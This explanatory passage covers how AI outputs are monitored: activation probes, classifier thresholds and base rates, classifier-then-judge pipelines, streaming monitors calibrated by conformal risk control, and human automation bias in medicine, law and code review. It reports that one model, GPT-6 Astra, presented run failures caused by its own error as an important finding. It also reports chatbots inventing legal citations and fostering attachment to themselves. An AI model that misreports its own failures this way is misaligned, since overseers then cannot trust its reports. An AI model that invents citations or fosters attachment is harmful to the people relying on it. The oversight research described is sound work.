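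A probe is a small classifier whose input is the answering model's activations, the thousands of intermediate numbers that model computes for each token. In *Safety Beyond the Interface*, Khatri, Prabhu and Neogi (2026) ran prompts through Llama 3.1 8B, an open-weight model from Meta, and saved the 4,096 activations from its last layer at the last token. They trained a probe to classify prompts as harmful or not from those numbers. The probe has 12.6 million parameters, about 0.16% as many as the model, and ran in under a millisecond, while the model typically took 50 to 500 milliseconds to generate text. A separate screening model would have added its own delay.

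On AEGIS 2.0, a set of labelled conversations, the probe caught 81% of the harmful examples, and 86% of its flags were correct. Its combined score was higher than the published scores of three screening models hundreds of times its size. On another set, BeaverTails, some of the larger models did better. Khatri and colleagues tested only one model and designed the probe to classify prompts. A chatbot may refuse a harmful prompt, so a flag on the prompt doesn't show that the output was harmful. Probes also need access to the model's activations. Developers and anyone who runs an open-weight model have this access, but a hospital that uses a developer's hosted model usually does not.

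### Turning a score into an action

A classifier or probe produces a score, and someone must choose the threshold at which software acts on it. Two rates describe how well the check works at a given threshold. Its *recall* is the share of harmful outputs it flags, and its *false positive rate* is the share of harmless outputs it flags.

Suppose the classifier in the medicine example has 95% recall and a 1% false positive rate. It flags 95 of the 100 harmful outputs and 9,999 of the 999,900 sound ones. Its *precision*, the share of flagged outputs that are harmful, is 95 / (95 + 9,999), or 0.94%. Because sound outputs far outnumber harmful ones, more than 99% of the flags are false alarms, even though the classifier labels about 99% of all outputs correctly.

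Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but lets more harmful outputs through. The table adds a lower and a higher threshold for the same million outputs, with invented error rates.

| Threshold | Recall | False positive rate | Harmful outputs flagged | Sound outputs flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 99% | 5% | 99 | 49,995 | 0.2% |
| Middle | 95% | 1% | 95 | 9,999 | 0.94% |
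| High | 70% | 0.1% | 70 | 1,000 | 6.5% |

The best threshold depends on what happens after a flag. An output filter that blocked everything above the middle threshold would withhold 9,999 sound answers, including doses that nurses needed. If a flag only sends the output to another check, a false alarm takes some computing or reading time, so a low threshold makes sense. A developer can combine blocking with further checks, for example by blocking outputs that score above 0.99, sending those between 0.3 and 0.99 to a judge, and taking no action on the rest.

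Companies sometimes report only one side of this trade-off. According to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026), Anthropic says that Claude Fable 5.2 triggers about 55% fewer safeguard blocks on legitimate requests than its predecessor. A better classifier could produce that result, but so could raising the old classifier's threshold for blocking. Readers also need to know what share of harmful requests the safeguards still block to tell these explanations apart.

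A classifier score of 0.9 can correspond to far less than a 90% chance of harm when harmful outputs are rarer in live traffic than in the training data. Suppose half of the training examples were harmful and the scores were accurate for that mixture. A score of 0.9 is then nine times as common among harmful examples as among sound ones. If live traffic has one harmful output for every 9,999 sound ones, the odds that an output with this score is harmful are 9 to 9,999, a chance of about 0.09%.

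The same problem makes test results look better than performance in use. On WildJailbreak, another set of labelled prompts, the probe that Khatri and colleagues built had 98.5% recall and 99.7% precision. If about half of the test prompts were harmful, those figures imply a false positive rate of 0.3%. At those rates, the probe would flag about 98 of the 100 harmful outputs in the medicine example and nearly 3,000 sound ones, so its precision would fall to about 3%. On BeaverTails, where it had 81% recall and 84% precision, the same calculation gives a false positive rate of about 15%, which would mean about 150,000 false alarms in a million outputs.

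### Passing suspicious outputs to costlier checks

Developers can keep the classifier's high recall and spare people most of the false alarms by adding a second check. The classifier scores every output, a model judge examines the ones it flags, and people read only those the judge also flags. Suppose the judge has 90% recall and a 2% false positive rate, and its errors are independent of the classifier's. On average, it flags 85.5 of the 95 harmful outputs it receives and about 200 of the 9,999 harmless ones.

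| Outputs sent to people | Harmful | Sound | Precision | Harmful outputs missed | Reading time at one minute each |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All of them | 100 | 999,900 | 0.01% | 0 | 16,667 hours |
| Those the classifier flags | 95 | 9,999 | 0.94% | 5 | 168 hours |
| Those the classifier and the judge both flag | about 86 | about 200 | 30% | 14 or 15 | 5 hours |

The judge has to examine only 10,094 outputs, about 1% of the total. But each added stage misses some harmful outputs, which then never reach the later stages. People reading the last group might conclude that the system works well, since almost a third of what they receive is harmful, and never learn of the 14 or 15 harmful outputs that the software missed.

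The second check's effect on precision depends heavily on whether its errors are independent of the first's, and in practice they rarely are. The sound outputs that the classifier wrongly flags are texts like the overdose leaflets and crime stories, which may look dangerous to the judge as well. The two checks may also have learned from the same data or belong to the same model family. If the judge wrongly flagged 20% of the sound outputs that the classifier had wrongly flagged, instead of 2%, people would receive about 2,000 of them. Precision would drop from 30% to about 4%, and the reading would take 35 hours.

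Running two checks and acting if either one flags an output also helps less when both tend to miss the same harmful outputs. If the classifier missed 5% of harmful outputs and the judge independently missed 10%, only 0.5% would get past both. If the judge missed everything the classifier missed, 5% would get past both, and adding the judge would catch nothing that the classifier had missed.

### A staged check for psychological risk

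Microsoft researchers built such a chain to detect eight chatbot behaviors that could contribute to psychological harm (Akpinar, Kim and colleagues, 2026, *Measuring Risk, Not Harm*). They looked for these behaviors because checking one output can't establish harm itself, which may develop over many conversations and depends on the user's circumstances. Four of the behaviors are claims the chatbot makes about itself: that it is conscious, has emotions, has a body or has lived a human life. The others are encouraging attachment to itself, presenting itself as a replacement for other people, promising to agree with the user whatever happens, and helping to invade someone's privacy.

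The team wrote prompts that were likely to provoke these behaviours and collected 47,062 responses from several models. A model judge labelled each response for the eight behaviours, usually with three votes per label. A human annotator checked 2,959 of the labels and agreed with 92.4%. The team chose that sample to include enough positive cases, which are rare, so the agreement rate may not apply to the whole set.

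The team trained a simple classifier for each behaviour on the judge's labels and chose the highest threshold that caught at least 90% of the positive cases in a separate set. The judge then checked whatever the classifier flagged, and the system reported a behaviour only if both agreed. The figures below are averages over the eight behaviours, measured on responses that the human annotator had labelled and the team had kept out of training.

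| Method | Precision | Recall | Share of cases the judge had to examine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier alone | 76% | 74% | 0% |
| Judge alone | 80% | 78% | 100% |
| Classifier, then judge | 86% | 76% | 27% |

On 10,066 responses from WildChat, a public collection of ordinary chatbot conversations, the classifier reduced the judge's work by 97.1% because few responses looked suspicious. The reduction is larger when the behaviour is rarer.

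These results also show how two checks can depend on each other. If the first stage caught 90% of the cases and the judge independently caught 78% of those, the combined recall would be about 70%, but it was 76%. The comparison is rough, since the 90% comes from other data and the figures are averages. However, the classifier was trained on the judge's labels, so it tended to send the judge the cases that the judge would detect. The cases that the judge missed were probably harder for the classifier too, and a third check built from the same labels would be unlikely to find them. Still, the combination had higher precision than either method alone, so the judge must have removed some of the classifier's false positives.

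The classifier and the judge disagreed more on data other than their own. Akpinar and colleagues ran them on 177 chatbot responses from a study of conversations linked to delusions, and a person reviewed every response that any method flagged. The flags were correct 66% of the time for the classifier, 88% for the judge, and 97% for the two in sequence. On a larger set of 6,237 responses from the same group of users, the classifier flagged 38%, the judge 21.5%, and the combination 15%. Many of the classifier's extra flags were for claims of consciousness or emotions, and the judge rejected most of these. Nobody reviewed all the responses in the larger set, so the figures don't show how many real cases each method missed.

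Flags also clustered within conversations. After a chatbot showed one of the behaviours, its next response was 3.6 to 7.3 times as likely as usual to be flagged for the same behaviour. The researchers propose watching for such runs, because a single affectionate remark may be harmless. But a detector's mistakes can cluster too. If a bedtime story sets off a false alarm, the next instalment probably will as well, so ten flags in one conversation are weaker evidence than ten flags in separate conversations. The researchers did not test whether the flagged conversations had harmed anyone.

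### Stopping an answer while the model writes it

Checks on a finished answer can come too late if the user has been reading it as it appeared. Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026), in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, studied a monitor that checks text as a model generates it. After each step, such as a line of reasoning or a turn in a conversation, another model scores how safe the text is so far. The monitor raises an alarm the first time the score falls below a fixed threshold. Software can then halt the answer, run a more powerful check or call a person.

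A check that runs after every step has many chances to raise a false alarm on the same answer, so the threshold has to take whole answers into account. The researchers set it with a method called conformal risk control, which uses a set of answers that someone has already labelled as safe or unsafe. Suppose *n* of these are safe, and a share *R* of them would trigger an alarm at some point under a given threshold. To keep the false positive rate at or below a target ε, the developer picks the highest threshold for which

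*n*/(*n* + 1) × *R* + 1/(*n* + 1) ≤ ε.

With 999 safe answers and a target of 1%, the formula allows nine false alarms, because 9/1,000 + 1/1,000 = 1%. The extra 1/(*n* + 1) is a margin for the limited size of the set. Because of this margin, a strict target needs many labelled answers. A 1% target needs at least 99 safe answers and a 0.01% target at least 9,999, since no threshold satisfies the formula with fewer.

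The guarantee holds on average over the sets of labelled answers the developer could have drawn, so the threshold from a particular set may let the rate exceed the target. A stricter method keeps the rate within the target for all but a chosen fraction of possible sets, but it usually sets a more cautious threshold, which catches fewer unsafe answers.

To test the monitor, Schirmer and colleagues had two models solve mathematics problems and treated wrong solutions as unsafe. Claude Haiku 4.5 solved 90% of the problems and the older Mistral 7B solved 26%. A model specialised in checking steps of mathematical reasoning produced the scores. False alarms stayed within the target, and when the monitor caught a wrong solution, it did so about halfway through on average. A more complex method, which learns how scores develop at every step, caught more wrong solutions but much later.

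The monitor's performance depended more on the scoring model than on the statistical method. On one set of harmful responses, the monitor used a classifier trained to detect harm token by token, and caught nearly all of them. On conversations in which testers had tried to get harmful answers from a chatbot, it used Llama Guard, a general-purpose safety classifier, and caught less than 80%. Another test used the probabilities that Mistral had assigned to its own words, which took almost no extra computation, on the theory that a model assigns lower probabilities when it makes mistakes. With a permitted false alarm rate of 30%, this method caught about half of the wrong solutions, compared with over 90% for the specialised scorer.

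Those permitted rates are high for a public chatbot. Even at 5%, the lowest rate in that comparison, the monitor would interrupt about 50,000 sound answers in the medicine example. The guarantee also depends on the labelled answers resembling the live ones, so a developer has to recalibrate the threshold when users or the model change.

The same method can instead limit the share of harmful answers that the monitor misses, though the monitor then raises more false alarms. Keeping misses to 5% requires at least 19 labelled harmful answers. If one output in 10,000 is harmful, a reviewer would have to read about 190,000 random outputs to find that many. Developers can provoke or invent harmful examples more quickly, but the guarantee then applies to answers like those, which may not resemble what real users receive.

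### Where model judges go wrong

A judge can explain its verdict fluently and still be wrong. RAND, the American research organisation, reports that existing judging methods suffer from bias, can be unreliable and often disagree with experts, particularly in specialised scientific and safety-critical subjects. For example, a judge that lacks information on the usual dose range for meropenem may approve a wrong dose because the answer is clear and shows its working. *Skewed Score* notes that a judge's biases can vary with the type of response, the scoring method and the subject, and proposes a statistical model to measure them. A judge that reliably recognises insults may therefore still be poor at recognising wrong doses.

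A judge may also share the weaknesses of the model it grades, especially if the two are the same model. If a chatbot misplaces a decimal point when it converts units, a judge built on that model may make the same mistake when it checks the answer. Akpinar and colleagues used a different model as the judge when they labelled their responses. This avoids having a model grade itself, but models from different companies may still share mistakes.

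Detailed criteria help a judge only if the score reflects how serious each failure is. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave models tasks from the regular work of Epoch AI, a research group, and graded the results on separate items. The two best models met 65% of the items on average, but the researchers still count a 65% result as a failed task. In one experiment, GPT-6 Astra set a limit too low, which caused 22% of the runs to return no answer, and then presented the failures as an important finding about the models it was testing. A judge that read only the finished report might have found it well argued. An answer about drug dosing could meet nine out of ten criteria, such as tone, clarity and sources, and fail only on the dose. Averaging would give it 90%, so a developer should have the judge reject any answer that gets the dose wrong.

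Some judges don't return a verdict. In the Microsoft study, GPT-5.4.2 did not reliably grade responses about invading someone's privacy, so the team had to use a different model for that category. If software treated a missing verdict as a pass, outputs on the most sensitive subjects could go through unchecked.

A developer can measure these errors by having people grade a sample of the judge's decisions, including outputs that the judge passed. But the graders may disagree with one another. OpenAI found that clinicians rating ChatGPT's responses on mental health agreed 71% to 77% of the time, so a judge that matched one clinician perfectly would still disagree with others on many cases.

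### Languages, dialects and fiction

A check with a low average error rate can still work badly for some users. Suppose 95% of harmful outputs are in English and 5% are in Polish. A classifier that catches 96% of the English ones and only 76% of the Polish ones has an overall recall of 95%, but a harmful answer in Polish is six times as likely to be missed. To find this gap, the developer needs labelled harmful examples in each language to measure recall separately. Akpinar and colleagues sampled only English conversations from WildChat, so those results don't show how well the detectors work in other languages.

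Dialect, by contrast, can cause false alarms. A word that is an insult in one community can be a friendly greeting in another, and "I'm dead" can mean that something was funny. A classifier whose training examples contain such words mainly in hostile messages will learn to treat them as warning signs. Khatri and colleagues caution that probes can inherit this bias and flag some styles of language disproportionately, though they did not measure it. If an output filter acts on those flags, it will block more acceptable answers for people who write in the affected dialects than for others.

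Fiction is hard to screen because the same sentence can be a claim or part of a story. Akpinar and colleagues tested their detectors on conversations with the companion chatbot Replika that users had posted online. The judge flagged 26.7% of the chatbot's responses as claims to have a physical body, far more than the classifiers did. Many of the flagged responses were role-play, in which the chatbot described its actions between asterisks. Such descriptions appeared in 77% of the flagged responses and 25% of the others.

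The researchers had left role-play out of the classifiers' training data, so the classifiers may have missed real claims in an unfamiliar style, or the judge may have mistaken fiction for real claims. A person would have to label the responses to find out, and even they might be unsure, since some users of a companion chatbot may not regard the story as fiction. A developer therefore has to decide in advance whether role-play counts and apply the same rule to the classifier and the judge. Otherwise, their results will differ for reasons unrelated to their accuracy.

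### Estimating how common harm is from the flags

When a developer screens every output, the share flagged can greatly overstate how common a fault is. In the medicine example, the classifier flags 10,094 outputs in a million, or about 1%, but only 100 (0.01%) have the fault. The flag rate is about a hundred times the true prevalence because almost all the flags are false alarms.

If the classifier's error rates are known, they can correct the figure. Let *p* be the prevalence, *r* the recall and *f* the false positive rate. The flagged outputs are the harmful ones that the classifier catches plus the sound ones that it wrongly flags, so

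flagged rate = *p* × *r* + (1 − *p*) × *f*.

Solving for *p* gives

*p* = (flagged rate − *f*) / (*r* − *f*).

In the example this is (0.010094 − 0.01) / (0.95 − 0.01) = 0.0001, which is the correct 0.01%.

However, the correction is very sensitive to *f* when the fault is rare. Suppose the actual false positive rate were 0.9% instead of 1%, with the same number of flags. The estimate would become (0.010094 − 0.009) / (0.95 − 0.009), or about 0.116%, which is 1,163 harmful outputs in a million instead of 100. If the actual rate were 1.1%, the formula would give a negative number of harmful outputs. Measuring a false positive rate of 1% to within a tenth of a percentage point takes about 38,000 labelled sound outputs, and an error of that size is enough to produce either result. Changes in traffic can also shift the rate. If a popular crime series led more people to ask for poisoning stories,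 false alarms would rise, and the developer might think the chatbot had become more dangerous.

OpenAI's best-known estimates are of similarly rare events. In October 2025, the company estimated the shares of ChatGPT users and messages that showed signs of a mental health crisis or emotional reliance on the chatbot.

| Sign | Share of users active in a week | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
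| Possible suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% (also counts suicidal thoughts and less explicit signs) |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

These figures count people and messages that showed signs of distress, not harmful answers or diagnoses. The categories overlap, so adding them up would count some people more than once. OpenAI calls the figures initial estimates that could change materially, and warns that small differences in measurement can have a large effect when events are so rare. It also accepts some false positives in order to catch enough of the real cases. It compares this to testing for a disease that affects one person in 10,000, where even a very accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones.

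OpenAI estimated that 0.01% of messages show signs of psychosis or mania, the same prevalence as in the medicine example. Its announcement gives neither the recall nor the false positive rate of its detection system, so outsiders can't work out how far the true figure might be from the estimate. Counting users is harder still, because each message a user sends is another chance for the detector to make a mistake. If the detector wrongly flagged one message in 10,000, independently each time, about 0.5% of people who sent 50 messages in a week would receive at least one false flag. That is seven times OpenAI's estimate of the share of users who show these signs.

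Reviewers can make such estimates much more stable by reading the flagged outputs. In the medicine example, the classifier and the judge together pass on about 286 outputs. If reviewers confirm that 86 of them are harmful, the developer can divide by the combined recall of 85.5% to estimate that there are about 100 harmful outputs in total. The false positive rate no longer affects the estimate, because the reviewers have removed the false alarms. An error in the recall also changes the estimate less. If the true recall were 75%, the estimate would rise only to about 115. But the developer still has to measure recall using harmful outputs found some other way, and reviewers have to read all 286 conversations about dangerous doses and judge each one correctly.

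## Checking by people

After the software has finished, a pharmacist reads the 286 flagged conversations, and she can make mistakes too. To catch the wrong meropenem rate, she has to notice that the number needs checking. She then needs time and either a dosing reference or enough knowledge of the drug to judge the number herself. She must also be free to reject the answer, even if a doctor is waiting for it or her employer has just paid for the chatbot. If any of these is missing, the wrong dose can go through even though a person officially checked it.

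Ordinary users, professionals and paid reviewers check outputs under different conditions. An ordinary user decides alone whether to believe an answer. A professional, such as a doctor or lawyer, takes formal responsibility for the result and may be punished if it is wrong. A reviewer who works for a developer or its contractor judges strangers' conversations all day and rarely learns what happened afterward.

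### How good outputs make checking harder

A wrong answer from a language model usually looks like a right one. A junior colleague who is unsure of a dose may hesitate or leave a gap, but a chatbot can write 13 mg as confidently as 1.3 mg. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of how AI affects clinical reasoning, considers it plausible that fluent text worsens automation bias, people's tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. But the review notes that none of the studies it found had tested the effect of fluency directly.

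A low error rate weakens checking in another way. Suppose a hospital chatbot gets one dose in 200 wrong, and a pharmacist checks 40 doses a day at three minutes each. She spends two hours a day checking and finds about one error a week, so finding each error takes ten hours. If a new model gets only one dose in 2,000 wrong, finding each error takes a hundred hours, or ten weeks at the same pace. She then has good reason to trust the model more, and her manager has good reason to give her other work, but as a result they may miss the errors that remain.

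The lack of an independent source matters most for difficult questions. According to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, people defer to an AI output more often when it is harder to verify. A pharmacist can look up a standard adult dose in seconds, but may have to search the literature for the dose for a two-year-old on continuous dialysis. She is therefore more likely to accept the chatbot's figure for the child's dose, which she most needs to check.

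Proper checking can also take longer than doing the work by hand. Dartmouth researchers analysed 146,000 messages between 10,105 patients and their primary care doctors, and compared the doctors' replies with drafts from several language models. According to C4TBH, a research centre, they found that a doctor can need more time to edit a draft than to write the reply from scratch. The drafts often added errors and irrelevant details. If a clinic introduces such drafts to save time and shortens the time for each message, its doctors have little choice but to send some drafts unread.

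### Doctors and planted errors

Researchers can measure automation bias by planting errors in a machine's advice and counting how many people follow the faulty advice. In the summer of 2025, 44 doctors in Pakistan took part in such a trial, reported in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. All had completed a 20-hour course on AI that included practice in critically evaluating its output. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six invented patients and could consult recommendations from OpenAI's GPT-4o. The researchers put deliberate errors into three of the six recommendations for half of the doctors and left the recommendations for the other half unchanged.

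Three other doctors then scored the diagnoses and the reasoning without knowing who had received which advice. The average score was 84.9% with error-free advice and 73.3% with flawed advice, a gap of 14 percentage points after statistical adjustment. The doctors' first-choice diagnosis was correct in 90.5% of cases with error-free advice and 76.1% with flawed advice. Participants did not have to follow the advice, and about 70% consulted the chatbot, according to NEJM Clinician's summary of the trial.

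The averages cover all six patients, although the advice contained errors for only three. If the flawed advice did no harm in the other three cases, the gap in the affected ones was about 28 points. Only part of this gap is automation bias, because the comparison group had good advice for those same patients. A doctor who recognised and ignored the bad advice would still have lacked that help. The trial had no group that worked without AI.

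Other experiments suggest that bad advice is worse than no advice. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a simulated diagnostic study of 223 health professionals. Incorrect AI recommendations reduced the participants' accuracy to well below their unaided level, while correct recommendations greatly improved it. Whether a tool helps overall therefore depends on how often it is right as well as how often people catch its errors.

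An earlier experiment with X-ray images shows the effect of experience. Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms, with a suggested rating beside each. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system. Twelve of the next 40 were wrong. The table gives the results that *Augmentation or erosion?* reports.

| Radiologists | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong |
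|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The three groups performed almost equally well when the suggestions were correct, so a hospital that looked only at ordinary cases would have seen little reason to prefer the senior readers. Experience helped when the suggestion was wrong, but even the senior readers then gave the wrong rating more than half the time. The system was simulated, and it offered a category rather than a written explanation like a chatbot's. It was wrong in almost a third of those 40 cases, far more often than a hospital would tolerate, and people who see an error once a month might be less alert than these radiologists were.

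### Warnings, hedges and training

A warning can direct attention to the answers that need it. Qazi, Ali and colleagues tested this in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (2026) with 72 doctors who had received AI training. Each assessed six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1, and three of the recommendations contained deliberate, clinically significant errors. Half of the doctors saw only the advice. The others also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark, plus a numerical rating and a red, amber or green light for each recommendation. The rating averaged scores from three language models of different families.

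Doctors who saw the warnings scored 7.6 percentage points higher. The 95% confidence interval runs from 1.4 to 13.9 points, so the benefit could be slight or large. Qazi and colleagues gave both warnings to the same group, so their comparison can't show whether the coloured light helped more than the general accuracy figure.

The result also depends on the other models detecting the error. The researchers planted errors that ChatGPT hadn't made by itself, and those may be easier to detect than a mistake that all four models share. If the models shared a mistake, the pharmacist would see a green light beside the wrong dose and might check less carefully than she would without it.

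A model's output can also include signals of uncertainty, either numerical scores or phrases such as "I'm not sure, but". *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) summarises earlier experiments in which these signals helped people identify unreliable advice and reduced overreliance. They work only if they appear on the answers that are more likely to be wrong. If a chatbot hedged every dose, a pharmacist couldn't tell from the hedges which ones to look up. Explanations are less dependable than signals of uncertainty. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that showing people a rationale for the machine's decision doesn't consistently reduce automation bias, and sometimes increases their trust in wrong advice.

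Designers can instead make people do some of the work before they see or accept an answer, for example by asking a pharmacist to enter her own estimate of the dose first. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (Biswas and Lin, 2026) reviews experiments on such "cognitive forcing" and concludes that it may reduce overreliance but require extra effort. Links to sources are useful only if people open them. The paper cites evidence that access to sources can help people spot wrong answers, but also that citations can raise trust even when they barely support the claim.

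Training alone seems to be a weak safeguard. Every doctor in the 2025 trial had spent 20 hours learning about AI, and the flawed advice still lowered their scores. But the trial had no untrained doctors for comparison, so the trained doctors might have done even worse without the course.

### What ordinary users check

Most users have no training, reference book or coloured light to help them check answers. Biswas and Lin collected conversations from two public datasets, ShareChat and WildChat, and used a language model to classify users' replies to answers. They counted "What is your source?" as checking and "No, that's ten times too high" as challenging. Users checked or challenged the answer in 28.7% of the 368,644 exchanges where they replied to a checkable claim or recommendation. In the rest, they went on without visible objection.

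Biswas and Lin did not determine which answers were wrong, so the 71% is not the share of wrong answers that users believed. Users may also have checked claims elsewhere before replying, which a transcript doesn't record. But the data leaves out answers that nobody replied to, so someone who read a dose, closed the window and gave the medicine isn't counted. The users chose to share their conversations or agreed to their collection, so they may not be typical.

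Often, even a user who tries to check an answer has no independent source to check it against. In the same exchanges, 31.9% of the answers referred to an outside authority, such as research, reports or experts, but only 1.33% contained a written-out web address. Including the other kinds of links and sources preserved in the records raises the 1.33% only slightly, though some links may have been lost when the conversations left the original apps. A user who asks "Are you sure?" gets a reply from the same model that made the claim, and it may repeat the mistake.

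User challenges are among the most useful log entries for a developer because users often explain what is wrong with an answer, which a thumbs-down doesn't show. Screening software could search for challenges and send the preceding answers to a reviewer, who would have to remember that users can also be wrong. Biswas and Lin found that checking and challenging were concentrated in some conversations, so the results would also overrepresent sceptical people.

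### Lawyers and invented citations

Many lawyers have filed documents that cite cases a chatbot invented, even though they have the skill to read a judgment, databases in which to find it, and a professional duty to check it. *AI Hallucination Cases*, by the French lawyer and data scientist Damien Charlotin, lists decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on invented material, along with some in which the court discussed an unconfirmed allegation.

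The list had about 712 decisions in late December 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025). It grew to 1,455 by 17 May 2026 and 2,184 by 10 October, tripling in a little over nine months. Vaquill, a company that sells legal data, counted 1,492 American entries in the October version, of which 885 involved people representing themselves and 587 involved lawyers. The American entries involving lawyers rose from 4 in 2023 to 14 in 2024, 207 in 2025 and 361 in roughly the first nine months of 2026.

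These figures count only faults that someone caught, usually after the person who signed the document had missed them. They are not error rates, because nobody knows how many filings lawyers prepared with AI or how many invented citations went unnoticed. Part of the rise must come from wider use of AI, and part may come from judges and opponents who now know what to look for.

Some faults are also much easier to catch than others. Legal Reader's *AI “Hallucinations” Are Now Showing Up in Court Filings* (2026) reports an analysis of 3,609 errors in American cases. Of these, 53% were citations to cases that don't exist, 26% were misdescriptions of real cases, and 20% were false quotations. An opposing lawyer can discover an invented case by searching a database for its name, but someone has to read a real case to discover that it was misdescribed. Misdescriptions therefore probably make up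 a larger share of the errors in filings than of the errors courts find.

The first well-known example, *Mata v. Avianca*, shows how checking can fail when the source isn't independent. Two New York lawyers cited at least six decisions that ChatGPT had made up. When the court and the opposing side questioned the cases, the lawyers submitted supposed copies of the opinions, which ChatGPT had also generated. In June 2023 the judge fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000. He objected more to their failure to correct the error than to the error itself.

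A more recent decision held a lawyer responsible for checking his own citations. In *Flycatcher v. Affable Avenue*, a trademark case in New York, a defence lawyer filed a brief in June 2025 that cited 60 cases, 14 of which didn't exist. He told the court that he had run the brief through three rounds of AI review, but he never checked the citations himself. When the judge ordered him to explain, his response contained another false citation, and so did a further brief he filed afterwards. In February 2026 Judge Failla found that he had acted in bad faith and entered judgment against his client without a trial. In October she ordered a payment of $38,877.59 to the lawyer who had reported the false citations.

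Judge Failla did not object to the use of AI. National Law Review's *From Hallucination to Sanctions* (2026) explains that she relied on an earlier appeal court ruling that lawyers must read and confirm the authorities they cite. Even on his own account, she wrote, the lawyer "would still have violated Rule 11 by submitting cases without reading them". Rule 11 is the federal rule that makes lawyers answerable for what they file. By this reasoning, lawyers must read the cases themselves, even if a machine has checked them repeatedly.

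The lawyer could have checked the cases with little effort. A random sample of five of the 60 cases would have had a 75% chance of including at least one that didn't exist, and a sample of ten would have had a 95% chance. He didn't look them up, even though he had the skill and access to the sources, and the court had warned him.

Lawyers can't safely leave the checking to specialised research tools either. These tools retrieve legal documents before they answer, but they still hallucinated at rates of 17% to 33% in a 2025 study by Magesh and colleagues, cited in UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026). They may have improved since. Vaquill counted roughly 30 to 40 entries that named a product sold to lawyers, although most entries identify no tool.

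Judges have made the same mistake. Dechert's *AI Hallucinations Take Center Stage* (2026) describes a temporary order by a federal judge in Mississippi that cited a nonexistent appeal decision, misidentified the parties, and attributed statements to people who didn't exist. A law clerk had used a generative AI tool, and the court said that the draft should never have gone on the public record. In October 2026 an appeal court removed the judge from the case. The law firm also mentions an Oklahoma judge who acknowledged that an order he had drafted with ChatGPT's help contained two invented citations.

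In court, the opposing side gains by finding errors in a filing, and an appeal court can review the judge's decision. A patient who receives a chatbot's message under a doctor's name usually has no such opponent or reviewer to catch mistakes. The legal cases suggest that professional responsibility alone doesn't make people check, and that errors may stay hidden much longer in fields where no opponent is looking for them.

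### What happens to code review when output doubles

Programmers routinely review one another's proposed changes, called pull requests, before merging them into the product. AI now writes many of these changes, but reviewers don't have correspondingly more time to read them.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) analysed 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer told staff to use AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer. The average number of pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. By then, the company attributed about 90% of pull requests to AI.

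| Measure | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests that at least one person reviewed | 89% | 68% |
| Pull requests with a written comment from a human reviewer | about 39% | about 21% |
| Pull requests that AI software reviewed | about 19% | about 84% |
| Median size of a pull request | 35 lines | 61 lines |

The number of pull requests grew by a factor of 3.1 while the number of reviewers grew by a factor of only 1.5, so pull requests per reviewer doubled. Excluding those that went through without human review, each reviewer handled about 1.6 times as many pull requests as before. If the reviewed pull requests grew in size as much as the rest, each reviewer handled roughly 2.7 times as many lines.

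The typical reviewer kept commenting on about three pull requests a month but roughly doubled the number they approved without comment. The company's data don't show whether reviewers read that code carefully. Good code may need no comments, but a reviewer can also approve a pull request with one click without reading it closely.

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found a similar trend across 224 organisations. People reviewed about 80% of pull requests with no trace of AI, and the share was typically about 8 percentage points lower for those with traces of AI. By June 2026, reviewers' comments per thousand lines had fallen to 36% of their early 2024 level for pull requests with traces of AI and 46% for the others. The pull requests without traces probably include some AI-written code, which may be one reason that both figures fell so far.

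At the company that He and colleagues studied, two measures showed no sign that more bad code got through. Reverts, which are pull requests that undo an earlier change, fell slightly as a share of all pull requests. Authors were also no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix in the same repository within one or two weeks than with a new feature. A sudden collapse in quality would probably have affected at least one of these measures, so the results are evidence against one.

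A steady revert rate is weak evidence that the reduced review was good enough. Developers revert a change only if they notice a fault and decide to undo the change rather than repair it. Suppose that 40 of 1,000 changes are faulty. Developers notice 20 of them, revert ten and repair the other ten, so the revert rate is 1%. Later they merge 2,000 changes, of which 160 are faulty. With less time to check each change, they notice 40 of the faulty ones, revert 20 and repair 20. The revert rate is still 1%, but the number of unnoticed faults has risen from 20 to 120.

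The total number of reverts can also rise while the rate stays steady. Reverts per developer went up about 1.4 times at the usage levels of April 2026, while all pull requests went up 1.8 times. Faults also take time to appear, so changes merged in the last months of the study had little chance to cause trouble before the data ended. He and colleagues acknowledge that counting reverts and quick fixes misses defects, outages and code that becomes harder to maintain.

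Not all of their results point to careless review. When they compared changes by the same author in the same month and allowed for size, the AI-written ones received about 9% more human comments after the target was announced and took about 20% longer to go from first human review to merging. People were just as likely to review AI-written changes as human-written ones. So reviewers seem to have given AI-written code at least as much attention as comparable human-written code, but had less attention for either.

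The company could learn what reviewers miss by having a second, unhurried reviewer re-examine a random sample of merged changes. It could also plant known faults in test changes and count how many of them reviewers find, as in the medical experiments. Either method measures the share of faults that reviewers catch, which the revert rate can't.

### Reviewers employed by developers

Unlike a doctor or a programmer, the pharmacist with the 286 flagged conversations applies the developer's written criteria to people she will never meet. The company uses her verdicts to calculate the figures it reports and to train its classifiers, so her errors can cause the classifiers to misjudge outputs she never read.

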